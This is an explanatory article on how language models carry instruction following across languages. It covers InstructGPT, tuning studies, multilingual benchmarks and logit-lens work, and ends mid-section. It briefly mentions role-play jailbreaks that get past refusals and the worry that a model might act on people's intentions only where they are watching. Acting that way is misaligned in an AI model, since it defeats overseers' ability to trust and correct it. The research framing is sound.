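# Can interpretability research explain how language models carry skills from one language to another?

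## The observation and the question it raises

Cross-lingual transfer is an improvement in one language that comes from training in another. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show it strongly. They first learn to predict text by training on an enormous collection in many languages, then go through a second, much shorter round of training in carrying out requests. Developers have often run that second round almost entirely in English, yet the resulting models also carry out requests in French or German.

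*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave the first prominent report of this, for OpenAI's InstructGPT model. In 2023 Jan Leike, who had led the project with Ryan Lowe, said that he did not know why the skill carried over and did not think anyone did. He wanted to know the mechanism inside the model. Interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of neural networks, aims to find such mechanisms.

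### How a language model works

A language model reads text as tokens, which range in length from a single character to a whole word. GPT-3, the OpenAI model on which InstructGPT is based, has a vocabulary built by byte-pair encoding, which starts with the smallest units and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a collection of text. Frequent English words become single tokens, while a word from a language with little text in the collection is usually split into several. An English sentence and its Thai translation have almost no tokens in common. If the model treats the two alike, the similarity must arise in the processing that follows tokenization.

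GPT-3 is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It has 96 layers and 175 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what each layer computes (*Multilingual Large Language Models and Curse of Multilinguality*, 2024). Each token enters the first layer as a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The running sum is called the residual stream. Because layers add to it, a late layer can still use what an early one contributed. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

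Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads carry information from one token's stream to another's, so that at a verb, for instance, the model can use whether the subject was singular. The MLP works on one token at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron has an input vector w_in and an output vector w_out, and adds f(w_in · x) w_out to the residual stream x. The product w_in · x measures how strongly the stream points along the input vector, and f is a fixed function that stays near zero unless that product is large. In August 2023 Leike told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours about a neuron that fires on concepts related to Canada. His team had automatically labelled all of the roughly 300,000 neurons in GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. He said the labels were mostly poor, partly because many neurons have several different functions.

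Training sets the weights. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in a real text, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts each weight slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This happens over billions of tokens. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported that 93% of GPT-3's pretraining text, by word count, was English. The other languages had very unequal shares. French had about 1.8% of the tokens, German 1.5%, Swedish 0.1% and Thai 0.01%, according to a table in *Beyond English* (2025).

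Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text it is given, even if that text is a request. Instruction tuning then trains the model further on examples of requests and good responses, so that it learns to carry out requests.

The same weights process every token in every language, so any change that training makes on English text is also a change to the model that reads German. This makes transfer possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the change affects the model's behaviour in German only if German text activates the parts that changed. For example, if tuning alters the output vector of a neuron that fires only on English words such as "the" and "of", behaviour in German stays the same. If tuning alters a neuron that fires on requests in both languages, behaviour changes in both.

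### What OpenAI's researchers saw

Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 in three steps, with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. They then ranked four to nine of the model's outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and a separate reward model learned to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts from customers trained the model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version produced in the first step.

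According to the appendix to their paper, an automatic classifier labelled around 96% of about 110,000 datapoints as English. The researchers thought the true share might be 99% or higher, because the classifier makes mistakes. The rest were in many other languages, including Spanish, French, German, Malayalam and Tibetan. If 99% is right, all of these languages together account for about 1,100 datapoints.

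So the fine-tuning data was almost exclusively English, but not entirely. The model whose outputs were shown also kept training on some of GPT-3's original pretraining text during reinforcement learning, to keep it from losing abilities it already had. Strictly, then, the InstructGPT experiments did not test what happens when a model's further training is entirely in English.

The researchers also did not measure the effect. They wrote that they "do not track these behaviors quantitatively" and showed examples instead. One prompt asked, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with more French prompts of the same kind, such as one asking for a story about a child who wants to know everything about the games of the gods. InstructGPT wrote the story, in which the frog, lost and exhausted, jumps into a time machine and lands in a starlit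 ancient city.

GPT-3's French was fine, but without more careful prompting it did not tend to treat the sentence as a request. InstructGPT had learned to do so from data with hardly any French in it. The researchers chose the prompts to illustrate this behaviour, though they did not select the outputs, and they noted that InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. Labellers were supposed to skip material they lacked the expertise to judge, and they sometimes used a translation service for simple instructions in languages they did not speak. This evidence establishes that the effect exists, but not how often the model succeeded or in which languages.

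Researchers have since measured the transfer in better-controlled experiments, and it persists with newer models and methods. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) used reinforcement learning in one language at a time, and much of the gain still carried over to the other languages.

### Leike's question

Leike raised the question on Twitter in February 2023, saying he wished someone would figure it out. He discussed it again with Filan that July in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. By then he was co-leading OpenAI's team on the alignment of superintelligence, the problem of getting AI systems that are far more capable than people to act as people intend. He recalled asking InstructGPT, in German, for a summary, which the model wrote in English.

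He used the example to point out that, after this training, a model could have treated German as outside its instructions and done something else with it. He granted that there are intuitive reasons for what happened, since people also carry skills across languages. He said that the effect had turned up in other settings, "but we don't know why."

The gap in understanding was uncomfortable because a second trained behaviour had not carried over to new situations. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Users soon found jailbreaks, prompts that get round the refusal, for example by asking the model to play a role. Leike contrasted instruction following, which held up in a new language, with refusal, which failed when a request was framed differently. He was not talking about refusals in other languages, which researchers have since studied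 separately. His complaint was that nobody could explain why one trained behaviour generalised and the other did not.

This matters for alignment because developers depend on good behaviour spreading from the tasks they supervise to the rest. Ouyang and colleagues noted that having people supervise a model on every task it performs would be prohibitively expensive. The worry, as Leike told 80,000 Hours, is that two models fit the training data equally well: one that acts on people's intentions everywhere, and one that does so only where they are looking. Language is a convenient way to test for this problem because the developers barely supervised German, yet any German speaker can check the result.

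### Whether anything needs explaining

The tweet started an argument on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers in AI alignment. In *Is InstructGPT Following Instructions in Other Languages Surprising?*, DragonGod (2023) did not see why Leike was puzzled. DragonGod argued that following instructions is a natural unit of behaviour, so a model that learns it in English should be expected to show it in Chinese, much as a system that learns to drive red cars can drive blue ones. DragonGod contrasted this with CoinRun, a video game in which an AI agent learned to reach a spot that had a coin on it, and kept heading for the same spot once the coin was gone. The agent's training was consistent with either goal, reaching the coin or reaching the spot, whereas DragonGod could see only one natural way to generalise from instructions in English. The argument assumed that the model was already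 competent in the other language, in which case whatever explains how language models translate would also explain how they follow instructions across languages.

Several commenters replied that people can expect a result without knowing its cause. One gave the example of hunter-gatherers in 10,000 BC, who would not have been surprised when lightning started a fire but could not have explained how. Another asked DragonGod for the argument by which natural abstractions would predict the result, but the thread does not contain one.

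DragonGod was right that once a model handles German well, there is no need to look for a separate ability to follow instructions in German. The frog story supports this, since GPT-3 could already write the French. But the argument depends on the model already handling the language well, and GPT-3's competence in other languages was itself unexpected. Its developers had deliberately not filtered the training text by language, and *On the Multilingual Capabilities of Very Large-Scale English Language Models* (2021) starts from the intuition that so little text in those languages should not be enough for a high-quality model of them.

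The claim that there was only one natural way to generalise looks weaker, and InstructGPT's behaviour is evidence against it. Answering a German request with an English summary fits a coherent rule, "do what the request asks, and answer in English", and almost every training example fitted that rule too. The claim also has trouble with refusal. "Do not help with crimes" seems as natural a unit as "follow instructions", but it did not hold up under a bit of role play. The claim would have predicted that both would generalise, so it does not explain why only one did.

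The most concrete suggestion in the thread was that the model may have circuitry that belongs to no particular language, and that tuning may mostly change this circuitry while language-specific parts go on translating into and out of it. In two replies, participants raised the weak points of this idea, asking whether anyone had established that tuning changes the shared circuitry and how a model would come to have it.

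### Three questions in place of one

Those replies show that "why does it transfer?" combines several questions. One is why a base model shares machinery between languages. Pretraining rewards predicting the next token, and a model could in principle use one set of neurons to predict German and another to predict English. If there is sharing, it must come from pretraining, because it is already there before tuning begins. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compared five base models with their tuned versions and found that the similarity between languages in the parts that handle subject-verb agreement was largely the same before and after tuning.

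A separate question is why training in English should change the machinery that languages share. Gradient descent changes whatever reduces the error on the training examples, and when those are in English, it can change the English-only parts of the model as readily as any others. Ouyang and colleagues report that tuning their largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3 (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations a second). In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), Lowe and Leike took this difference as a reason to think that tuning "unlocks" abilities the model already had. They may well be right, but a small change could still affect only English, and the amount of computation doesn't show which parts of the model changed.

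Transfer also varies across languages and behaviours. In *GRPO Beyond English*, it was less effective for Swahili and Telugu. If all transfer runs through a common core, we need to explain why that core works poorly for some languages. Some of the pattern may not be linguistic. The experiments in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) suggest that part of the apparent transfer is a better fit to the format of the test.

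### What an explanation could deliver

An answer to any of these problems can be more or less complete. Researchers could locate the parts of the model involved, down to particular neurons or attention heads. They could also change the behaviour by acting on those parts, for instance by switching them off and showing that instruction following then fails in both German and English. They could predict new cases before testing them, such as how well a model tuned in English will follow instructions in Thai. And they could derive the result from the training, by showing why this data and algorithm had to produce shared parts and then alter them.

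Philosophers of science have long made similar demands. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply them to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that looks for causal mechanisms. They count an explanation as valid if it concerns the model itself rather than the software around it, refers to real entities inside the model, traces a continuous chain of causes and yields testable predictions. The companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), uses the same definition. They consider an appeal to general laws a virtue but not a requirement. They take this virtue from Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who in 1948 described a scientific explanation as a sound deduction with at least one general law among its premises. DragonGod's argument has roughly that form but lacks the law, because nobody has shown that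 neural networks always generalise along natural lines, and jailbreaks suggest that they do not.

Researchers can find the parts of a model without understanding them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two research teams who studied the same algorithmic task and explained the same model in ways that seemed valid but relied on contradictory mechanisms. Experiments that act on the parts can help decide between such explanations, but they leave questions about training unanswered. Suppose someone finds neurons that respond to requests in both German and English, and shows that removing them makes instruction following collapse in both languages. That would be a real discovery about the finished model, but it would not show whether English tuning created the arrangement or used one that already existed, or how much German the pretraining text had to contain for the arrangement to form. GPT-3's pretraining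 text had about 2.9 billion tokens of German and 27 million of Thai. A derivation from the training would have to account for the effect of that difference.

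## How far instruction tuning in one language carries over to others

*Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models* (Chirkova and Nikoulina, 2024) reports a cleaner test than the InstructGPT experiments. The researchers, at Naver Labs Europe, tuned a model in English alone and had people who read the other languages score its answers. "Zero-shot" means the model gets no tuning examples in the test language.

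### Tuning in English only

The study used the 7-billion and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2, a family of base models from Meta. Only about 2% of Llama 2's pretraining text is in languages other than English. The study also used TowerBase-7B, the smaller Llama 2 after further pretraining on a balanced mix of ten languages. The tuning examples came from two English datasets, Dolly and LIMA. Dolly has 15,000 examples written by crowdworkers. LIMA has 1,000, which its creators carefully chose from sources such as StackExchange and WikiHow to show that a small, good dataset is enough.

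The researchers tested the tuned models in English, French, Portuguese and Russian. Native or fluent speakers at the lab graded answers to 30 prompts per language, scoring each answer 0, 1 or 2 on six criteria: helpfulness, use of the right language, fluency, factual accuracy, logical coherence and harmlessness. Answers in the wrong language lost points only on the language criterion, because the researchers excluded them from the averages for the other five.

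The main model, the larger Llama 2 tuned on Dolly, scored 1.77 for helpfulness in English and 1.35 on average in the other three languages. Factual accuracy fell from 1.80 to 1.46. Its scores for using the right language, fluency and coherence stayed between 1.8 and 1.9. So the model usually gave a fluent answer in the user's language, but the answer was more often wrong than in English. It explained the rules of sports popular in the United States well in English but often made them up in the other languages. It also made more calculation mistakes and had trouble finding rhymes. In Russian it occasionally invented words.

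This loss of accuracy may come from pretraining rather than tuning. A model pretrained on little French text may recall fewer facts when the question is in French, however well it has learned to answer questions. Chirkova and Nikoulina did not measure the base models' factual knowledge in each language, so their scores cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of tuning.

The prompts also included extra conditions, such as answering briefly or in a scientific style. The main model met 62% of these in English and 65% in Russian, so average compliance did not drop. Individual conditions showed much larger differences. When told to format its answer as a web page, the model complied 57% of the time in English and 14% in Russian. When told to answer in a different language from the prompt, it complied 47% of the time for English prompts and 79% for Russian ones. English-only tuning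 seems to have made the model less likely to switch to another language when prompted in English.

Changing one ingredient at a time gave the following human ratings, where "other" is the average of French, Portuguese and Russian:

| Base model and tuning data | Helpfulness, English | Helpfulness, other | Right language, other | Fluency, other | Factual accuracy, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
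| Llama 2 13B, Dolly | 1.77 | 1.35 | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.46 |
| Llama 2 13B, Dolly plus translations | 1.79 | 1.09 | 1.96 | 1.82 | 1.24 |
| Llama 2 13B, LIMA | 1.60 | 0.94 | 1.27 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 1.87 | 1.19 | 1.71 | 1.88 | 1.42 |
| TowerBase 7B, Dolly | 1.80 | 1.24 | 1.89 | 1.94 | 1.31 |

With 30 prompts per language, differences of a tenth of a point mean little. Still, TowerBase answered in the right language more reliably than the Llama 2 model of the same size, but was no more factually accurate. Adding machine translations of Dolly into the three test languages also helped the model answer in the right language but did not improve its accuracy.

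### Data size and learning rate

The model tuned on LIMA came close to failing outside English, which testing only in English would not have revealed. Its helpfulness score was 1.60 in English, not far below the other models' scores, but 0.94 in other languages. There, it often answered in the wrong language, and many of its answers were incoherent.

LIMA differs from Dolly in content as well as size, so Chirkova and Nikoulina repeated the experiment with Dolly cut down to about LIMA's size and got similar results. This points to the number of examples as the cause. They describe the problem as overfitting to English. All their models trained for the same number of steps, so training on 1,000 examples repeated each one many more times than training on 15,000 did. The repetition gives the model more opportunity to learn to answer in English regardless of the language of the request.

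The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, also affected the models' answers. The researchers tried three values. At the lowest, the models were undertrained, and in some languages their answers were less relevant to the request. At the highest, which was a hundred times the lowest, they switched to English or mixed languages within an answer. The middle value worked in all four languages for every configuration except those with LIMA, which overfitted at all three values.

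The researchers chose the learning rate by checking sample answers in all four languages. Their result shows that English tuning data can be enough when the settings are chosen this way, but a developer who chose them by English performance alone might not get the same transfer.

The experiment has other limits. French, Portuguese and Russian are all high-resource languages, and the researchers did not try reinforcement learning, which InstructGPT used. Much of the other evidence on open-ended requests relies on automatic graders, but the researchers found that one such grader, GPT-3.5, gave the LIMA model 1.52 for helpfulness outside English, while people gave it 0.94. They attribute the difference to the grader's known preference for long answers.

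### Whether a few other languages are necessary

Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), by contrast, reported in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* that tuning in two or three languages is "both necessary and sufficient" for effective transfer. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 3,200 conversations, at first all in English. Then they replaced 200 English conversations at a time with ones in Spanish, Russian, German, Chinese and French. GPT-3.5 graded the models' answers to 300 prompts in each test language on a six-point scale.

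Scores in languages with a fair amount of pretraining text rose sharply when a second tuning language was added, and levelled off at three. A language benefited about equally whether or not it was in the tuning data. Scores stayed poor in Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, the languages with very little pretraining text. The models answered in those languages, but mostly with nonsense. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored much higher, but a second tuning language was still essential.

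The disagreement about whether English is enough comes partly from the scoring. Kew and colleagues gave the lowest possible grade to any answer in the wrong language, whereas Chirkova and Nikoulina scored the language separately. The other tasks in Kew and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. Extra languages also helped a lot with simplifying sentences, where the score again included a penalty for the wrong language. They helped only marginally with finding answers in a passage. They brought no consistent gain on a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a letter, and no gain on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

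The amount of training also differed. Kew and colleagues made 2,000 updates on 64 sequences each, or about 40 passes over their 3,200 conversations if each sequence held one. That is close to the conditions under which Chirkova and Nikoulina saw overfitting to English. Neither team ran the other's recipe, so the difference in training is a plausible but untested explanation. Still, the success with Dolly shows that a second language is not always necessary, although Kew and colleagues' recipe needed one, mainly to teach the model to answer in the language of the question.

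In the third study from this period, *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) used PaLM 2, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages. They translated 4,640 English examples into 11 languages and tuned a separate model on each of the 12 versions. A larger PaLM 2 then compared each model's answers in a given language with those of the model tuned in that language. A score of 50 meant the two were equally good. Even Hindi, the weakest source language, gave scores above 30 in nine of the 11 other languages.

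Shaham and colleagues found that these models consistently answered in the language of the request, whichever language they had been tuned in. They suggest that PaLM 2's multilingual pretraining explains this. Replacing 1% of the English examples, about 40, with examples in other languages still clearly improved the answers in those languages and in others that were absent from tuning. With three or four tuning languages, the average score in absent languages came close to 50. The models already answered in the right language, so the extra languages must have improved something else, but the researchers do not say what.

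More recent experiments have found a similar benefit on tasks where the language of the answer cannot affect the score. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) did 220 tuning runs on Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 base models with up to 8 billion weights. The tasks were arithmetic word problems, scored on the final number, and calls to software tools, scored on an exact match. Models tuned on English plus one other language beat those tuned on English alone in 74% of comparisons on languages absent from both tuning sets. The median gain was modest, at 1.6 points for the word problems and 3.4 for the tool calls. Performance in English also improved in 75% of comparisons.

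In those runs, though, the second language was added to the English data, so the bilingual models trained on twice as many examples, although the new ones were translations. *Multi-SFT* (2026) compares tuning data in many languages with the same source data left in English. Seven of nine models did better on multilingual tests when tuned on the multilingual data, and seven of nine did better on English tests when tuned on the English data, mostly by small margins. So adding a language can help English, but replacing English examples tends to lower English scores slightly.

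### Which language to train in

If a model learned instruction following in English and then applied it to other languages through some form of translation, English ought to be the best language to train in. The evidence is mixed. In Shaham and colleagues' experiment, English gave the best average result, and Italian and Spanish were also consistently good. But the examples in every other language were machine-translated from English, and translation errors may have put those languages at a disadvantage.

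They also looked for properties that predict how well a language works as a source. Similarity to the target language did not help much. In a separate test on seven Slavic languages, Croatian and Czech transferred to Russian better than Serbian did, though Serbian shares the Cyrillic script with Russian. The amount of pretraining text in the source language was also a weak predictor, with a correlation of only 0.22 with average transfer to other languages. This is compatible with Kew and colleagues' finding that performance is limited by pretraining text in the test language, rather than the source language. The result may not apply to rare languages, because all 12 languages studied were among the 50 most common in PaLM 2's pretraining.

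In *Deep Exploration of Cross-Lingual Zero-Shot Generalization in Instruction Tuning*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2024) tuned mT5, an older multilingual model, on either 51 Korean datasets or 62 English ones, avoiding translated data. They then tested it on new kinds of task in the other language. Transfer worked in both directions, and on many tasks the model did nearly as well as one tuned in the test language, especially once the researchers matched the wording and format of the prompts.

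The largest comparison so far, *GRPO Beyond English*, uses reinforcement learning instead of example responses. It covers nine models of up to 8 billion weights, each trained separately in 11 languages on puzzles and mathematical problems that a program can generate and check. In GRPO, the training method, a model attempts each problem several times (eight here), and training makes the better attempts more probable. Every trained model was then tested in all 11 languages, plus Italian, Korean and Portuguese.

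On the kinds of problem used in training, accuracy in a language usually rose most when the model had trained in that language, but training in another language often helped nearly as much. Training in French raised accuracy in French by 25.6 percentage points, and training in Spanish raised it by 24.6. English was often not the best language to train in. It raised accuracy in Chinese by 20.5 points, less than Russian did. For Swahili, English produced the smallest gain, 17.3 points, compared with 32.2 from training in Swahili. On kinds of problem absent from training, the gains were smaller, and training in the language of the test lost most of its advantage. For example, training in English raised accuracy in German by 8.7 points, the same as training in German.

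These figures come from models that were also rewarded for reasoning in English, which they did about 90% of the time, whatever the language of the problem. The transfer measured is therefore mostly in using English to solve problems written in other languages, such as Thai. Other runs rewarded models for reasoning in the language of the problem. On problems in a language they had not been trained in, those models reasoned in that language only 35% of the time and in their training language 51% of the time. As with Llama 2, the skill carried over more readily than the tendency to use the right language.

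Training in one language can also hurt performance in others. The already instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B lost an average of 20.7 points on hard mathematics problems in languages other than the one it trained in, while the base version gained 14. Training in English mostly avoided such losses. After training in Swahili or Telugu, some Qwen3 models also collapsed on tasks with English content, yet kept their performance in the training language. These results show that an average gain can hide a large loss, but some of the failures may go away with better settings, since the researchers ran each configuration only once and used the same settings for all of them.

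Tuning a model on another language can also improve its score more than tuning it on the target language. In *Cross-lingual Transfer Dynamics in BLOOMZ*, Samantaray and Jyothi (2025) took a multilingual model that had already been instruction-tuned and tuned it further on 103 reading-comprehension questions in one language. Each correct answer was a short span of the passage, and the model was scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. In Odia, a language of eastern India, BLOOMZ scored 25.9 before the further tuning. It scored 48.1 after tuning on Odia questions, 49.9 after German and 56.4 after Russian, but only 31.7 after English.

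Before the extra tuning, BLOOMZ sometimes gave the right Odia answer with Bengali letters mixed in. Tuning it on 103 German questions removed some of these errors, though so few questions cannot have taught it much German or Odia. Tuning on a language could also make the model worse in that same language. Its F1 score in Gujarati fell from 60.8 to 43.7 after tuning in Gujarati. Samantaray and Jyothi attribute such losses to answers that ran on too long. In a German example, the model had correctly answered "Persia", and after tuning it added a phrase about the end of the Muslim conquest. F1 is very sensitive to such changes in how the model presents an answer. The experiment covers a single model and task, and Samantaray and Jyothi say the mechanism remains unclear.

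*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) reports a less dramatic case in tool use, with training only in Spanish and tests in Italian, Dutch and French. The average score for using the right language in tool-call arguments rose from 45.6% to about 58%. With ordinary tuning on examples, French gained 21 points while Dutch lost two.

### The gap in current models

Tests of finished chatbots cannot isolate transfer, because companies no longer tune them almost entirely in English, or at least do not disclose how much of each language they use. The tests do show how much of a gap between languages remains in practice.

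Several benchmarks measure instruction following across languages, often with conditions that a program can check, such as a banned word. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) built one with 1,667 tasks in 23 languages. *XIFBench* adds up to five conditions to each of 558 instructions in six languages. *IndicIFEval* (2026) covers 14 Indian languages with about 800 examples per language. Some examples are translated from English, and others are built on local material because a translated test can miss what people in a region would ask.

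The strongest models still perform worse outside English, though the gap is much smaller than it was for the models of 2023. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asia, Google's Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 87.9 on reading comprehension in English and 81.7 in low-resource languages. *DeepSEA* attributes the drop to errors in following instructions. The model often paraphrased the answer when the prompt told it to copy it from the passage. *LoWAgent* (2026) tests models that operate websites, including GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and Gemini models. All did worse in low-resource languages than in English, and the drop was far larger for open-weight models than for commercial ones.

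The gap between high-resource and low-resource languages is closing. *M-GATE* (2026) plots translation scores against model release dates. Between the earliest and latest releases, the average score rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 for high-resource languages. The best recent models scored about 0.74 on low-resource languages. Translation is a different task from instruction following, but a model must be able to write in a language to follow instructions in it.

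In *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied which part of a multilingual task makes it difficult. For example, a user might ask in Spanish for a Chinese summary of an English email. The researchers produced 27 versions of each of 90 short tasks, covering every combination of English, Spanish and Chinese for the instruction, the material and the answer. They tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An answer counted as successful only if it had the right meaning, was in the right language and met the stated conditions.

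The language of the answer made much more difference than the language of the instruction or the material. Once the answer had to be in a different language from the rest, it hardly mattered whether the instruction and the material were in the same language. The scoring favours this result to some extent, because a Chinese answer containing the English word "Room" failed, and a third of the tasks tested for such leftovers. Even so, the result agrees with the older experiments, where models understood requests in other languages better than they kept to the right language in reply.

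Safety training probably depends on transfer more than most other training does. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading AI developers, reports in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training is rarely done in languages other than English, and that when it is, it covers a handful of high-resource ones. If that is accurate, a model's refusal to help with a biological weapon depends on transfer in most of the world's languages, and researchers are still working out the limits of that transfer.

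### Values and tone

Instruction tuning also shapes a model's manner, such as how cautious it is or how readily it criticises. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examines whether Claude models have the same manner in different languages. The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations in which people had asked for something without a single right answer, such as advice on a job. The sample was drawn equally from three models and from the 20 languages most common on Claude's website. A Claude model marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, each response expressed. A statistical method then reduced these values to four axes, each with a group of values at either end.

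Claude's position on the axes varied with the language, even after the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the user's expressed values. The largest difference was on the axis between warmth and rigour. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was warmer and more inclined to affirm people's ideas, while in English and Russian it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Two people who ask for comments on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could come away with different impressions of how good it is.

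The four axes capture only about 15% of the variation in values. The AI news site The Decoder pointed out that the labels came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the family under study, and that Anthropic could not fully rule out bias in how it labels different languages. If the model labels ordinary Arabic politeness as warmth, some of the measured difference between languages comes from the labelling.

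Anthropic does not know why Claude's manner differs between languages. The company suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data, or that text in some languages comes disproportionately from settings such as professional writing. It is also unclear whether Claude should behave identically in every language, since conversational conventions differ. The tuning data was in more than one language, so the study cannot show how far values transfer from one language to another. It does show that a model can follow instructions in 20 languages while its manner varies somewhat between them.

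### What a mechanism has to account for

Any explanation of cross-lingual transfer has to fit these regularities:

- Tuning in English alone can produce useful instruction following in other languages, even when those languages made up about 2% of pretraining. It does little for languages that the model barely met there.
- Answering in the right language is partly separate from carrying out the request. It breaks down when a model trains too hard on a small English dataset, and a few hundred examples in one other language can largely restore it.
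- Factual accuracy lags behind fluency and relevance.
- English has no fixed advantage as the training language, and similarity between languages is a poor guide to how well they transfer.
- Training in one language can improve another while harming a third, or harm the training language itself, depending on the model and the task.
- A small amount of variety in the tuning languages helps languages that are not part of the mix, including on tasks where the language of the answer makes no difference to the score.

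## Whether the middle layers work in English or in a code shared by all languages

Researchers have two main accounts of how a model represents text in its middle layers. In the English-pivot account, the early layers turn German text, for example, into English-like representations, the middle layers work on these, and the late layers turn the result back into German. In the shared-space account, the middle layers use representations that belong to no single language, and the model has to convert English text into them just as it does German. Languages share representations in the middle layers in both accounts, but only the English-pivot account gives English a special position there, which implies that English should be the best language to tune a model in.

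### Reading a middle layer with the logit lens

Most of the evidence for an English pivot comes from the logit lens, a method for turning the vectors inside a transformer into words. To predict the next token, a transformer compares the final residual-stream vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product, which gives every token a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The vector in a middle layer has as many entries as the final one, so researchers can apply this last step early. If x_j is the vector after layer j (rescaled as the model rescales its final vector) and u_t is the stored vector for token t, the lens gives token t the probability

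P_j(t) = exp(u_t · x_j) / Σ_s exp(u_s · x_j),

where the sum runs over all tokens s in the vocabulary. At the last layer, this is the model's actual prediction. At an earlier layer, it is what the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used this method to test the already common idea that chatbots "think in English". One of its prompts for Llama 2 lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" (flower) and leaves its translation, 花, blank. In the 7-billion-weight version of the model, the lens shows "flower" in the middle layers and 花 at the end, although the prompt contains no English.

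To measure this across many words, the researchers chose Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations, so they could read off one probability for each language at every layer. In the largest version, which has 80 layers, translation into Chinese went through three phases. Up to layer 40, the lens spread its probability almost evenly over the 32,000 tokens. From layer 41 to 70, a few tokens had nearly all the probability, and the English word was much more probable than the Chinese one. In the last ten layers, the Chinese word became more probable than the English one.

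English also came first when the model had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence, a task that required no translation. The pattern was weaker when the model only had to repeat a word, and the Chinese word's probability rose alongside that of the English word. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenization affects these results. All their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words and 13% of the Russian ones, and the detour through English seemed smaller for languages with their own tokens.

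Wendler and colleagues proposed that Llama 2's middle layers work with concepts rather than translating everything into English, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model trained on so much English. On this reading, English is a pivot in meaning rather than in vocabulary, which puts their position close to the shared-space account. They also measured how closely the middle-layer vectors line up with the stored token vectors. Until about layer 70, this alignment was about 20% as strong as the alignment of the token vectors with one another, and it then rose to about 30%. Much of a middle-layer vector's content therefore has no direct bearing on the next token and does not show up in the lens.

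### English words behind longer texts

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argued in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that English plays a stronger role. They had Gemma-2-27B, Mixtral-8x22B, Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B write whole sentences instead of single words. They classed Gemma as trained on one language and Aya on 23, with the other two in between. The study covered English, French, German, Dutch and Mandarin.

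For each word that a model produced in another language, the researchers checked whether the lens had shown its English equivalent at an earlier layer. It often had for content words, such as nouns and verbs, but in Llama and Aya it usually had not for function words, such as articles and prepositions. When Llama produced a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the lens showed English words for "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun), but not for "du" or "le". For Mandarin, the lens showed an English equivalent for 71% of words in Gemma, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama and 41% in Aya. The lens showed less English in models trained on more languages.

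The missing function words count against a literal version of the pivot account. A model that composed an English sentence and then translated it should produce "the" before "le". The model seems instead to select the main concepts in a form close to English and work out the grammar directly in French.

Schut and colleagues also tested whether English-like representations affect the output. They used steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. To steer a model towards love, for example, one can subtract its activations for "hate" from those for "love" and add the difference to the residual stream while the model writes. They built such vectors for 72 target words from sentences in each language, and used a second vector to push the model towards the desired output language. They counted steering as successful if the text contained the target word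 and remained coherent.

Vectors built from English sentences worked better than those built from any other language, including the one the model was writing in. Schut and colleagues reasoned that if the space were universal, every language should have supplied roughly equally good vectors. This is stronger evidence than the lens readings, because the intervention changed what the models wrote. But the models were trained on far more English than Dutch, so English sentences may give a less noisy estimate of a concept that belongs to neither language.

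Some of their other results point towards a shared code. When they blended a model's activations for the same prompt in two languages, such as "the capital of Canada is" in English and Dutch, the model generally still named the right city. This suggests that the model represents the fact and the language partly separately. Llama, however, tended to answer in English.

### Why a language-neutral state can look English

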